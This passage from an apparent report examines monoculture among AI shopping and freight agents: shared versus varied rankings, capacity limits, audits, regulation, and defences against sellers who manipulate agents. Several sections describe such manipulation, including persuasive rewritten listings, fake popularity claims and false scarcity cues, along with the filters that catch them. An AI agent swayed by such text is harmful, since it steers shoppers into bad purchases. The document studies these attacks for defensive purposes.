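These conditions can fail under other models of error. In the Plackett-Luce model, which builds a ranking by drawing one item at a time, with better items more likely to be drawn, an independent ranking has no advantage over a shared one of the same accuracy. With 15 items and one common type of random error, buyers can do better by sharing a ranking than by using independent rankings that are equally accurate.

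The harm also requires an algorithm that is moderately better than the alternatives. If it is only very slightly better, one firm may use it while the other keeps its recruiter, and if it is much better, both firms gain from sharing it. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are modest. With three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 from the shared algorithm and 0.552 from separate recruiters. In another example, the loss is about 4%.

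Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when each firm chooses the advice that suits it best, the total quality of the people hired is at least half of what the best combination of choices would achieve. This holds for any number of firms and sources of advice. In the laptop example, the shoppers lose only about 1% compared with using one agent of each kind.

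This limit assumes that a ranking is at least as likely to put the better of two candidates ahead as behind. A seller who sways an agent can make that false. Kleinberg and colleagues also give a weaker limit for biased rankings, in which the best total is at most this many times the actual one:

**1 + 1 ÷ (1 − δ)²**

Here δ measures the bias. If a ranking can be twice as likely to get a pair wrong as right, δ is 0.5 and the limit rises from 2 to 5. If the bias is unrestricted, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. The result is therefore reassuring about honest mistakes, but much less so about successful manipulation.

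### When the best product doesn't sell out

The results change if the shop can order more of laptop A, because each shopper then gets their agent's first choice, regardless of who goes first. The average gain is $73.88 with the shared agent and $71.43 with a shopper's own agent, so both shoppers do better on average with the shared one.

Most shopping is closer to this second case. A retailer usually has many identical toasters, and a manufacturer can make more. Kleinberg and Raghavan's argument matters more for used goods, concert tickets, hotel rooms and the limited stock in a Black Friday sale. For an ordinary toaster, the reason to want many different agents has to be something else, such as protection against manipulation.

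### Many buyers looking for hidden bargains

Variety can help far more when there are many buyers and the goods are scarce. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market with many firms and more applicants than jobs. Each firm sees a score, which is the applicant's true quality plus a random error. A good applicant with an unlucky score gets no job if all the firms share that score, but needs only one high enough score if the firms score applicants separately.

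If very large errors are rare, then as the number of separate firms grows, they end up hiring only the best applicants, no matter how inaccurate each firm is. Peng and Garg give the example of Alice, who is better than Bob but has a 25% chance of scoring lower on any one test. If ten firms test them both, each person's best score matters. With errors spread evenly over a fixed range, the chance that Bob's best score beats Alice's is about 1%.

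The same could happen with holiday flats. Suppose 500 travellers use 25 different agents to book from 1,000 flats. If one agent underrates a good flat, another will probably find it, so the travellers fill most of the best flats even though no agent knows which those are. This doesn't work with toasters, because a shopper whose agent overlooks the best toaster gains nothing when another shopper's agent finds it.

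Peng and Garg also found that when firms share a score, every applicant who gets a job gets it at their favourite firm, because anyone who passes one firm's test passes them all. This benefit matters less in shopping, because sellers rarely care which shopper buys their product. A more relevant finding is that applying to more firms improves an applicant's chances when firms score separately, but not when they share a score. A market with many agents may likewise favour sellers who can afford to appear on every platform and adapt their listings to each one.

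The published version of *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2024) includes a test with real prediction models. Having firms use different models usually beat having them share a typical one, but did not always beat having them share the best one. Peng and Garg trained 45 simple models, each using a different pair of facts about a person to predict whether that person's income was above a certain level. They then simulated five firms that each "hired" 1,000 people. In Texas, using five different models beat sharing even the best of the five in 47 of 50 trials. In California it did so in only 19 of 50, although it beat the average of the five in 44.

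The condition about large errors matters because the effect reverses if huge errors are common enough, as Peng and Garg (2024) proved in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets*. With enough separate firms, applicants then have the same chance of a job regardless of quality. A bad applicant needs only one firm to overrate them wildly, and more firms make that more likely.

Manipulation could produce such errors. The owner of a damp flat may find a tenant by fooling just one of the 25 agents. When goods are scarce, variety among agents helps good sellers whom most agents overlook, but it also helps bad sellers who can fool only one agent. When goods are plentiful, fooling one small agent is worth less, because the seller still misses sales through the others.

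### Three objections to a single algorithm

The strongest defence of monoculture is *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), by Hedden and Raghavan. Raghavan was one of the researchers who first showed that monoculture can do harm. The paper examines three objections to having every firm use the same algorithm, and concludes that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose. It is mainly about hiring.

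The philosopher Kathleen Creel and others worry that if firms share an algorithm, they will all reject anyone it rates poorly. Hedden and Raghavan reply that with 100 applicants and 90 jobs, ten people go without a job under any system, though monoculture changes which ten. A firm that can't have the top-ranked applicant hires the next one, so an applicant rejected by one firm may still be hired by another.

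Hedden and Raghavan show that using one algorithm can be more or less likely to shut out a whole group than using many, depending on what we assume about the algorithms. One algorithm can more easily be biased than 90 can, but people can also miss out when no algorithm ranks them last. If every firm ranks an applicant second and each has a different favourite, that applicant gets no job. Hedden and Raghavan add that bias may be easier to find and correct when there is only one algorithm to inspect.

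This reply is convincing for jobs but not for most products. A person can take only one job, while one toaster model can fill every order. If every shopper uses the same agent and it always prefers one toaster to another, the second toaster may never sell, even if the agent rates it almost as highly. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge this difference with the example of film awards, where every jury could choose the same actor. They expect juries to vary their choices anyway, because viewers would lose interest in identical ceremonies, but toaster buyers have no such reason to differ.

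Under a single algorithm, people may have too little power to improve their prospects, or too much power to game it. Hedden and Raghavan answer the first worry by saying that a good algorithm responds to things people can change, such as education. They also note that the extra chances in a varied system often go to those with the most time and money.

They discuss a model in which gaming raises one score a lot and leaves the others unchanged, while real improvement raises every score a little. In this model, a single algorithm seems to encourage more gaming than several would. They reply that an applicant facing many algorithms could still pick one firm and game its test. They also suggest combining the algorithms into one, called an ensemble. If it averages their scores, gaming one of them achieves little.

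This defence is incomplete for sellers who adapt to buying agents. An applicant who games a hiring algorithm gains about the same thing, one job, whether many firms use the algorithm or only one does. A seller who games a buying agent gains more when that agent has a larger market share. Hedden and Raghavan don't consider this difference, or the fixed cost of discovering a trick.

The ensemble idea applies to shopping, but how well it protects buyers depends on how it combines scores. Suppose ten models score each listing and a seller's trick adds 10 points to one model's score. The average rises by 1 point, but the highest score can rise by 10. Hedden and Raghavan mention an ensemble that uses the highest score, which would reproduce Peng and Garg's result for honest errors. With dishonest sellers, that ensemble could be as easy to trick as its most vulnerable model. Averaging protects buyers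 only if the trick fails on most of the other models, and persuasive text that works on one model often works on others.

Another objection to a shared algorithm is that several independent judges collectively know more than one, as in Peng and Garg's market. Hedden and Raghavan find this objection more compelling, but they reply that real judges make correlated errors, that firms can look for better information if the shared algorithm misses good people, and that an ensemble can use everything the separate judges know.

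They tested the last point by simulating firms that hired from a pool of 1,000 applicants. Firms hired the best people when they used an ensemble that averaged all their scores. They did almost as well with separate scores, and noticeably worse when they all used a single ordinary score. They admit that building an ensemble may be impractical, since someone has to collect all the information and pay for all the judging. A company that makes a buying agent could consult several base models, but would find it harder to get its rivals' records of returns and complaints.

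### Who tries the new toaster?

Monoculture can also limit what buyers learn, because a shared algorithm may never give a good new option a chance. Hedden and Raghavan consider this perhaps the best objection to monoculture. Suppose a new toaster gets two bad reviews from unlucky buyers. An agent that always picks the product with the best record won't choose it again, so the toaster won't get the reviews that would correct the mistake. No shopper wants to buy a toaster that is probably worse just to inform the next shopper.

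Hedden and Raghavan modelled this with two options whose success rates nobody knows. One thousand users arrive in turn, and each picks the option with the better record so far. In the monoculture, everyone sees all earlier results, while users in the varied market see only their own group's results and a few early ones shared with everyone. At the end, the researchers pooled all the results and checked whether these identified the better option. The pooled results failed to do so less often when users were in separate groups, and more groups reduced failures further. Hedden and Raghavan also proved that monoculture fails more often whenever the process runs long enough.

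This argument suits shopping better than hiring, because shoppers can all choose the same option, while firms that can't get their favourite candidate have to try someone else. Hedden and Raghavan simulated hiring too, with 100 candidates over 200 rounds, and separate beliefs still did better than a single ordinary one. An ensemble made better choices than either, and was about as good at revealing the best candidates.

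But the varied market in the toaster example has separate *information*, which is different from having separate agents. If ChatGPT, Grok and Muse all read the same two bad reviews, they may all avoid the new toaster. Having several agents helps only to the extent that their users learn different things or the agents interpret the reviews differently. The problem also shrinks if even a few shoppers ignore the agent's advice or have unusual tastes. Hedden and Raghavan point out that Google, Netflix and other large platforms already show some less certain results to learn about them.

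### Fifty agents and twenty carriers

These models leave out what happens when prices and stock respond to the agents' choices. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) studied this in a simulated freight market. Fifty AI agents each had one load to ship every day for 30 days, with 20 carriers to choose from. The agents ran on small commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each agent saw the carriers' prices, ratings, specialties and total capacity, and named its top three. The platform offered the load to each in turn until one had room.

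In each simulated market, GPT, Claude and Gemini agents had the same most frequent first choice of carrier on day one. That carrier drew up to 38 of the 50 requests (76%). In one market it was carrier 18, the cheapest of the established carriers with high reliability, so the agents had agreed on a sensible choice rather than made a shared mistake.

One carrier couldn't take all 38 loads. At an average of 16 tons each, they came to about 600 tons, and even the largest carrier could take only 70 tons a day. Full carriers turned loads away, and carriers with too much demand raised their prices. In one run, the favourite's price reached the maximum within 13 days, and its share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%. New carriers with few or no ratings got the overflow, which let the good ones build up a record.

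Ezaki and colleagues measured concentration as the share of recent first choices that went to the three most popular carriers. That share fell from 79% on day one to 42% by the end of the month, still more than twice the 18% that random choices would give. Slower price changes delayed the decline but led to about the same result, so the capacity limits caused most of it. As choices spread out, the average price rose from 0.53 to 0.96 units and shippers' surplus (the value of the service minus its price) halved.

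The researchers then tried several remedies with GPT agents, comparing each with markets where concentration had settled at 46% on average:

- **Showing remaining capacity** cut concentration to 29%, a fall of about a third, and doubled the shippers' surplus from 0.19 to 0.41. Agents could see when a carrier was filling up and choose another, so the pile-up never formed.
- **Mixing GPT, Claude and Gemini agents** gave 41%. With only five runs, this could easily be chance.
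- **Keeping the list in a fixed order**, instead of shuffling it for each agent, made no clear difference.
- **Showing how popular each carrier was** made no clear difference either.

Mixing the models did little because all three preferred the same carrier at the start, but they behaved differently later. When all 50 agents ran on Claude, concentration never settled above 31%, while all-Gemini markets reached 51%. The choice of model therefore mattered more than whether the market had several. Ezaki and colleagues don't establish why Claude differed.

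Longer lists also gave the agents more options in common. With GPT agents, concentration stayed between 26% and 31% when each agent saw up to ten carriers, then rose to 43% when each saw all 20. Much of this rise follows from the overlap between lists, since agents can't all choose a carrier that most of them haven't seen. Showing each shopper a different short list would spread purchases out, but some shoppers would miss the best product.

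### What the freight market leaves out

Carriers in the simulation changed their prices by a fixed rule and never tried to influence the agents, such as by rewriting their listings. Ezaki and colleagues expect the effect to be stronger if carriers do try, for example with AI-written sales pitches. They found that mixing models made little difference when the agents agreed on a good carrier without being manipulated, but they didn't test whether a mix would resist a deceptive carrier. All the agents also had nearly the same instructions, so real companies' agents might agree less.

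Limited capacity both caused the trouble and corrected it, but most consumer goods are not so limited. If 38 of 50 shoppers choose the same good toaster and the shop has plenty, all 38 get a good toaster at the advertised price. But if the toaster is bad and its seller has swayed the agents, no shortage will push buyers towards something else. The toaster could keep its 76% share until returns, bad reviews or a repair to the agent reduced it.

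The freight results are more directly useful for hotel rooms and concert tickets. Agents that want the same hotel can all gain by spreading out, but models do this poorly without help. Ballestero and colleagues distinguish *primary* monoculture, where agents happen to behave alike, from *strategic* monoculture, where they respond alike to a reward for matching or differing. Live information about remaining rooms reduces agents' need to guess what others will do. It could also give sellers something new to manipulate, since a false "only two rooms left" might make an agent hurry.

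### How much better does one agent have to be?

When stock is plentiful, choosing between one agent and many means weighing accuracy against exposure to manipulation. In the earlier example, a trick shifted 5% of purchases and cost anything up to $1 million to find. The expected share of buyers exposed to such a trick was 50% with one shared agent and 5% with ten separate ones.

Suppose every purchase the trick diverts is a bad one. Manipulation then spoils 2.5% of purchases with the shared agent and 0.25% with the ten agents. Buyers are better off on average with the shared agent if it chooses well at least 2.25 percentage points more often than the others. A lead of that size is quite plausible today because agents still make so many ordinary mistakes, as Visa's test showed.

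The answer changes if a trick is strong enough to shift 20% of purchases. Manipulating the shared agent then gains an attacker $2 million, which is always worth the effort. Manipulating any one of the ten separate agents gains $200,000, which is worth the effort a fifth of the time. Manipulation therefore spoils 20% of purchases with the shared agent and 4% with separate agents, so the shared agent needs a 16-point lead to serve buyers equally well. A large operator's better defences would reduce the lead it needs.

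Both figures assume that a trick works on only one agent. If it works equally well on all ten, variety gives no protection, and buyers are better off with the shared agent if it is even slightly more accurate. Buyers could also do worse with ten agents, because a seller can develop a trick on whichever one is easiest to fool and then use it on the rest.

Variety helps buyers most when agents are about equally accurate and are fooled by different tricks, or when they compete for scarce goods and make different mistakes even when nobody is tricking them. Buyers lose accuracy when they have to use clearly worse agents to get variety. Variety changes almost nothing when the agents have different names but favour the same products for the same reasons, as the freight agents did on their first day.

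## What would make widely used buying agents robust?

When a company makes its buying agent harder to fool, all the agent's users benefit at once. But no defence blocks every trick, so shoppers also need agents that fail in different ways, operators who notice problems quickly, and rules that give someone a reason to pay for protection.

### Looking for sales pitches

An operator can check each listing for manipulation before the agent's ranking takes effect. In *SCI-Defense*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge score listings from 0 to 1 on five persuasive devices: appeals to authority, claims of popularity, urgency, attacks on rivals, and a story that leads the reader towards a purchase. They tested the judge on text written by CORE, the method that did best in the live-web test. One CORE text, about a customer who had tried several engine hoses and found the rivals disappointing,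 moved a hose from tenth place to first.

The filter turns the five scores into one:

**suspicion = weighted average of the five scores, or 0.5 + 0.6 × (highest score − 0.65) if that is larger**

The second part applies only when the highest score is at least 0.65. If suspicion reaches 0.55, the listing goes to the bottom of the ranking. A listing with one score of 0.7 and otherwise low scores gets a suspicion of 0.53 and passes, while one with a score of 0.8 gets 0.59 and drops. The operator can therefore tell the seller which device caused the demotion, and the seller can appeal.

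The filter caught 90% of the CORE texts that imitated step-by-step reasoning and 96% of those that imitated customer reviews. It blocked 449 of the 467 attacks that had pushed a product or web page into the top three. In a smaller test, paraphrasing or shortening every listing blocked attacks about as well, but it did more harm to honest sellers. Between 4.0% and 4.5% of their items lost a place in the top three, while the filter cost only 0.6% of them theirs.

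The filter did much worse on text that contains no argument. The table shows how often it flagged some simpler changes, and how often each change raised a product's rank without the filter.

| What the seller added | Flagged | Raised the product's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Fake signs of popularity | 100% | 21% |
| Claims of expert approval | 100% | 19% |
| Invented quotations | 70% | 13% |
| Citations | 13% | 13% |
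| Statistics | 3% | 14% |
| A confident tone | 2% | 13% |
| A list of every possible use | 1% | 18% |

The AI judge doesn't check whether a claim is true, so a false claim about battery life made in a calm tone would probably pass. Yu and colleagues say that a complete defence needs a second check that compares claims with the shopper's request and the catalogue. They used one older model, GPT-4o mini, to write the attacks, rank the products and judge the text, so the judge may more easily detect text in its own model's style. They have not yet run a full test against sellers who know the five devices and avoid them.

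Even a small error rate matters in a large catalogue. The filter flagged 1.2% of honest texts. If a marketplace had a million listings and 1% were manipulative, then at the rates in the main test the filter would correctly flag about 9,300 and wrongly flag about 11,900, so most of the sellers it demoted would be honest. People would have to review the flags, and the judge requires an extra model run for every listing it checks.

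### A defence that worked on five models

*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence called GEO Defender against seven methods of rewriting web pages for AI search. The rewritten pages kept their original facts, so a fact check would not have caught them.

GEO Defender first uses a small ranking model trained on sets of three pages: an original, its rewritten version, and another honest page on the same subject. It learned to rank both honest pages above the rewritten one without changing how the honest pages compared with each other. The ranking model then passed its top five of ten pages to the language model that wrote the answer. That model also received tips on judging sources, which an AI analyst had compiled by comparing answers that were swayed by the rewritten page with answers that weren't. The tips included examples of honest pages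 that look suspicious.

Building the defence took only 36 examples, from three of the seven methods. The table shows how often each model used the rewritten page as a source in 616 tests covering all seven methods.

| Model | No defence | Warning in the instructions | GEO Defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45% | 36% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53% | 48% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 49% | 5% |
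| Kimi K2.7 Code | 53% | 50% | 7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 51% | 51% | 8% |

The warning helped GPT-5.5 most, but partly by making it rely less on all pages, including honest ones. Its use of honest pages fell from 90% to 72% of the no-attack level with the warning, but only to 87% with GEO Defender.

The tips carried over between models. When Li and colleagues gave a model tips compiled with a different one, it used the rewritten page in only 4% to 9% of tests. DeepSeek's tips protected Claude slightly better than Claude's own did. But the small ranking model stayed the same throughout and provided much of the protection. On GPT-5.5, it cut the rate from 45% to 10% by itself, and adding the tips cut it to 5%. An operator that changes its base model often may therefore not have to rebuild its defences each time.

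The tests used search answers rather than products and counted every use of a rewritten page as a successful attack, even though the page was as truthful as the original. In a shop, the same training could demote a listing because its seller had added exact sizes and clear headings. Operators would have to train the ranking model to demote only rewrites that don't help the buyer, which is much harder to teach.

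### When agents share a defence

If a defence works on every model, a small company can buy it instead of building its own. But if every agent uses the same filter, a trick that gets a seller past it in one agent will work in all of them.

In the earlier market of ten equal agents, swaying any one of them is worth $50,000 to a seller. Suppose finding wording that evades a filter costs $60,000, and adapting that wording to each agent costs another $10,000. If every agent has a different filter, an attack on one agent costs $70,000 and loses money. If the agents are otherwise unchanged but all use the same filter, the seller spends $60,000 once and $100,000 on the ten adaptations, for a total of $160,000, and earns $500,000.

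A shared filter can also fail without an attacker, as CrowdStrike's security software did. If an update made the filter flag every listing that mentions a certificate, certified car seats could disappear from all ten agents' results on the same day.

Operators could reduce this risk by sharing examples of attacks but training their own filters, each on a different selection. The filters would lose some accuracy, and operators would pay for the training several times over.

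### Variety at each step

A trick changes a purchase only if the agent retrieves the listing, ranks it highly and then chooses it. Agents can differ at any of these steps, and each difference can make a trick that works on one agent less likely to work on another.

Brand names are a poor guide to how many different base models are in use, because companies can build agents on other developers' models, which is easier than training their own. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had more than 84% of the world market for AI agents of all kinds in May 2026, according to *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* from the Autorité de la concurrence, France's competition authority.

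Suppose three equally popular agents run on one base model and search the same product feeds. Their makers wrote different instructions, but the model processes each listing using the same learned associations. The transfer between the agents might be 0.9. The table shows how the effective number of targets changes as the agents become less alike. The transfer values are illustrative.

| Three equally used agents | Transfer | Effective number of targets |
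|---|---|---|
| Same base model and same sources | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Same base model, but each agent retrieves only half the texts tuned for another | 0.45 | 1.6 |
| Different sources, and base models on which the text keeps half its effect | 0.25 | 2.0 |

The three agents in the first row are equivalent to about one agent. Using different sources helps even with the same base model, because text can't affect an agent that never retrieves it. But adding sources helps very little if they all repeat the seller's description.

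Different ranking criteria help most when they use information that sellers can't write. One agent might rely on return rates, another on laboratory tests and a third on repair records. A seller could still fake reviews or send better products to the laboratory than to customers, but it would need a different trick to fool each agent. Collecting this information costs money, and retailers that hold return records may not want to share them.

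Shoppers' own preferences are another source of variety. Suppose a seller's edit adds 0.1 points to a product's score. If every shopper wants the same thing and two products tie, the edit wins the seller every sale. Now suppose shoppers have different priorities, and the gap between the products' scores is spread evenly from 1 point in the rival's favour to 1 point in the seller's. The edit then changes the choice of only 5% of shoppers. This protection doesn't require anyone to accept a worse product, but it does require the agent to have information about each shopper's preferences. If shoppers ask only for "a good television", the agent will fall back on the same defaults for all of them. An agent that asks about games, room size and budget may be harder to manipulate as well as more useful.

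### Can one company train models that fail separately?

A company could try to create variety by training several models on the same data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) works out when this succeeds. It measures how often all the models get the same case wrong.

If each of *k* models learns from separate data and has a chance *q* of getting a particular case wrong, all of them get it wrong with probability *q*^k. Three models with a 5% error rate on that case fail together about once in 8,000 times.

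With shared data, the answer depends on where the mistakes come from. Training involves random choices, such as a model's starting values, and some mistakes result from an unlucky choice. Training again with new random choices then helps. Cohen and colleagues prove that, if the training method is stable enough, the chance that all *k* models fail on a case is at most

**(2*q* + √ρ)^k**

Here *q* must be below 50%, and ρ is the chance that the prediction for this case changes when a model is retrained on a fresh sample of data with the same random choices. The limit holds for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of possible datasets. If *q* is 5% and ρ is 1%, then for at least nine in ten datasets, three models fail together less than 1% of the time. This limit is much weaker than the one separate data gives, but it shrinks quickly as the company adds models.

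Other mistakes come from gaps in the data. Suppose one product in 1,000 is an unusual but excellent kind of shoe, and the shared data covers 1,000 products chosen at random. There is a 37% chance that the data contains no such shoe. All the models may then reject it, however many the company trains. With 5,000 products, the chance falls to 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues prove that some blind spots can be removed only with more independent data. In the worst case, the amount needed grows with the logarithm of 1/γ, where γ is the chance of joint failure that the company will accept.

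A company with a fixed amount of data may do better to train two models, each on half the data, than one model on all of it. In the setting that Cohen and colleagues analyse, the two models can have a lower joint error than the single model, although each is less accurate by itself.

These proofs cover yes-or-no questions and random cases, but not ranking, models built on the same pretrained base, or sellers who search for a shared mistake. Still, they explain why running one base model three times is weak protection. If the model hasn't learned to treat a certain kind of claim as unreliable, each run is likely to accept it.

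### Leaving close choices to chance

An agent that always buys the product with the highest score turns tiny differences into large ones. If two toasters have equal scores and split the sales, a seller who adds 0.1 points to one of them wins every sale. The agent could choose at random instead, with better products more likely to be picked. The logit formula used for the ACES models does this:

**chance of purchase = e^(k × score) ÷ (sum of e^(k × score) over all products)**

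A higher *k* makes the agent stick more closely to its scores. The table shows the effect with two products.

| Rule | Sales won by a 0.1-point edit to one of two equal products | How often the agent buys a product that is 1 point worse |
|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 | 52.5% | 27% |
| *k* = 3 | 57% | 5% |
| *k* = 10 | 73% | Less than 0.01% |
| Always the top score | 100% | Never |

When *k* is 1, the edit gains the seller 2.5 percentage points instead of 50, but shoppers get the worse toaster more than a quarter of the time. Raising *k* to 3 keeps most of the protection, and shoppers get the worse toaster only 5% of the time.

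Randomness makes manipulation less profitable but may not stop it. With a million purchases and $10 profit on each, gaining 2.5 percentage points of sales is worth $250,000, still more than the $100,000 cost in the earlier example. Randomness also protects shoppers best when they need it least, such as when a seller's edit decides which of two equal toasters they get and they lose nothing either way. Even with *k* at 1, a false claim that adds 3 points to the score of one of two equally scored products would win it 95% of sales.

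An agent could avoid giving shoppers much worse products by choosing at random only among those within, say, 0.1 points of the best. But the sudden jump in sales would then occur at the edge of this group, where a small edit can take a product from no sales to an equal share. Random choice also lets new products occasionally sell and collect reviews. Shoppers who want the highest-rated product should be able to turn random choice off.

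### Noticing a problem in time

An operator can release each update to a small group of users first. If an agent makes 10,000 purchases a day and an update causes it to get 5% of them wrong, releasing the update to everyone leads to 500 bad purchases a day, while releasing it to 1% of users leads to five. The operator can also compare what the old and new versions buy while both are running.

The drawback is that users outside the first group keep the old version's flaws for longer, which matters when sellers are already exploiting one. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority tells businesses to act especially quickly when a faulty agent deals with large numbers of people. An operator may therefore need a faster process for urgent repairs, with automatic tests and an easy way to undo a bad repair.

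Sudden changes in demand can reveal a successful trick. Suppose a product normally accounts for 200 of an agent's 10,000 daily purchases. That number will usually vary by about 14 by chance alone. A trick that adds 5 percentage points raises it to 700, which the operator can spot within a day. One that adds 0.2 points raises it to 220, which could easily be chance. Patient sellers can therefore stay hidden by using weaker tricks, although they earn less.

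A jump in sales can have innocent causes, such as a discount or a good review. The operator can check whether the price or listing changed just before the jump, and whether shoppers later returned the product. Comparing sales through several agents also helps, because a discount should raise sales through all of them. But a trick that works across agents would do the same, so this comparison wouldn't distinguish it from a discount.

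Test listings can reveal weaknesses before any seller exploits them. The operator runs the agent in a mock store on pairs of listings for the same product, one plain and one containing a known trick. The operator can then hold back any update that makes the agent favour the listing with the trick. These tests are inexpensive, but they cover only tricks that someone has thought of. They also have to be changed regularly, because an agent tuned to pass a fixed set of tests may learn to handle only those tests.

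### Checks by people outside the company

Shoppers can't tell from an operator's own tests whether to trust the result. An outside auditor can use a randomized mock store like ACES to measure what influences the agent.

Such audits take many trials. Suppose a product has one-eighth of sales and rewriting its listing raises that by 5 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual level of statistical significance, an auditor needs about 800 trials with each version of the listing. Detecting a rise of 1 point takes about 18,000 trials with each. Audits can therefore find strong tricks with relatively few trials, but showing that an agent has no small bias takes many more, and the agent's next update may change the result.

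Auditors should also measure how much a defence harms honest sellers, because an operator that reports only the share of attacks it blocked could score 100% by demoting every seller. Yu and colleagues reported how many honest products lost their place. They also set their filter's thresholds before the main test and counted only attacks that had worked without the filter.

The Autorité ran a small test of how two agents recommend products and cite sources. PPC Land's *France flags lock-in risk* reports that the websites an agent visited most were not always the ones it cited to the user. The authority called the results illustrative and not statistically significant, and they describe the agents as of May 2026. Even so, they suggest auditors need records of what an agent read, because its own list of sources may be incomplete.

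Giving agents verified facts would address deception more directly. A laboratory could measure battery life, a standards body could confirm a safety certificate, and a store could report how many buyers returned the product. The agent would use these facts and ignore the seller's version. Yu's filter already does a little of this by looking for star ratings in a description that contradict the store's figure.

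No experiment has measured how well full verification would protect buying agents. The closest evidence is from Wen and colleagues. Their best defence made agents check claims against other web pages, but it still let through many unsuitable products. Checking against verified figures should work better, since web pages may themselves be wrong. But testing every phone cable would cost more than most shoppers would gain, so it makes sense to start with products where mistakes are dangerous or expensive, such as car seats. Agents would also share the same verifiers, so a bribed laboratory could mislead every agent that relies on it.

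### Whose agent is it?

Operators will use these measures only if they have a reason to. LaMontagne's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* describes Shahidi and colleagues' distinction between two kinds of agent. A "bowling-shoe" agent belongs to the store or platform where the shopper uses it, like the shoes a bowling alley rents out. A "bring-your-own" agent belongs to the user, who can take it from one store to another.

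A store's agent has better data about products and purchases than a shopper's own agent, which could help it detect manipulation. But the store may earn more when its agent recommends certain products, and shoppers can't easily tell when it does. A shopper's own agent has less reason to favour a particular store, and if shoppers bring different agents, a store's customers won't all rely on the same one. Those agents may still run on the same base model.

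Courts and stores will help decide which kind of buying agent people can use. In March 2026, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon, after Amazon accused Perplexity of using its site without permission. Such rulings help stores that want to admit only their own agents.

### A store and its sellers can exploit the same weakness

A store's incentives affect how much harm its sellers can do. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulated a store with six sellers and one AI shopping agent. The store chose how much its rankings depended on product quality and how much on seller payments, and it could add badges. Sellers chose how much to pay and how aggressively to manipulate their product descriptions. The store and sellers learned by trial and error over 20,000 rounds, without communicating. The table shows the shopper's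 average gain, which is the quality of the chosen product minus its price.

| Who learned | Shopper's gain | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No one | 0.303 | |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Store only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Store and sellers | 0.191 | −37.1% |

When the store and its sellers both learned, the shopper lost more than twice the 17% or so expected from adding their separate effects. The store sold the positions that the agent favoured, and sellers of poor products bought them and then added manipulative text. Affonso calls this vertical tacit collusion, because a store and its sellers exploit the same bias without agreeing to do so.

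Surprisingly, sellers helped shoppers when the store ranked honestly. Affonso attributes this to makers of better products earning more per sale and having more to spend on their descriptions. But the simulation's profit formula includes no cost for manipulation. A more likely reason is that manipulation worked best near the top of the list, where an honest ranking had already put the best products.

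Whether sellers' learning helped or harmed shoppers depended on the store's ranking rule. In a separate test with fixed rules, it still helped them when payments counted for two-thirds of the ranking, but greatly harmed them when payments alone determined the ranking. Removing the agent's biases eliminated nearly all the extra harm from the store and sellers learning together. Human review helped less, and when people independently overrode half of the agent's choices, their loss was still 15%.

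The size of these losses depends heavily on the simulation's assumptions. Being listed first added 1.3 points to a product's score, while the whole range of quality added only about 0.1. Newer models generally have a weaker position bias. The simulated store also earned money only from sellers' payments, so it lost nothing when shoppers got poor products, whereas a real store can lose money from returns and customers who don't come back. The simulation therefore shows how the harm could arise, but doesn't predict how large it will be.

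It also suggests a defence that takes only a few more runs of the model per purchase. An agent can rank the same products several times, shuffling the list each time, and average the results. This removes most of the advantage of list position, which a store can sell, but the store still decides which products the agent sees.

### Who pays for a bad purchase?

When an agent makes a bad purchase, the shopper loses money and an honest seller loses a sale, but the agent's operator is usually best placed to prevent both losses. In the earlier example, a $100,000 defence would save shoppers $250,000, but an operator that bears less than 40% of the loss has no financial reason to buy it. Requiring the operator to refund bad purchases would give it a reason only if shoppers noticed them. If shoppers complained about one bad purchase in five, refunds would cost the operator $50,000. It would have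 to pay at least twice the shopper's loss in each proven case for the defence to be worth buying.

In The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, the law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher argue that existing rules assume a person is doing the shopping. Warning labels and bans on false advertising, for example, rely on a person reading the label or seeing the advertisement. They propose standard labels for agents, checked by outside auditors, showing which sources an agent consults, how it weighs recommendations and whether it favours affiliated sellers. They would also let users move their preferences and purchase history to another agent, require an "off button", and have any new rules expire unless lawmakers renew them.

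Disclosure could help manipulative sellers as well as shoppers. If a label gave the exact weight of each ranking signal, those sellers would not have to work out the weights themselves. Companies could publish their sources and business links but show the detailed weights only to auditors. Letting users move their data makes it easier to leave a bad agent, but does little for them if the new agent has the same weakness.

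Regulators have mostly started by applying existing law:

- **France:** The Autorité de la concurrence's *AI agents* recommends close attention to how agents select and rank products, and to whether people can really use rivals of the agents built into their phones and other services. It also wants public experts to study agents technically and asks companies to let users move their data. These are recommendations, not orders.
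- **United Kingdom:** The CMA holds a business responsible for its AI agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company designed the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can face a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. A comparison service that uses an agent should disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks results and any links with suppliers.

The UK rules soon applied to Muse, the agent with the most orders on Forter's network. When Muse launched in the UK on 24 November 2026, the CMA (2026) announced that Meta had changed its terms and conditions to make them fairer after several weeks of discussions. The CMA said that suppliers must understand and act on the risks of their agents, and that it would keep reviewing how Muse works in practice.

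The CMA also works with the UK's data protection, financial and communications regulators through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026) explains how existing rules apply to personal agents. The four regulators then wrote to ministers about what they expect of companies, in a letter published on 16 November (DRCF, 2026). *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes the regulators' complaint that companies' engagement "has not been consistently early or open".

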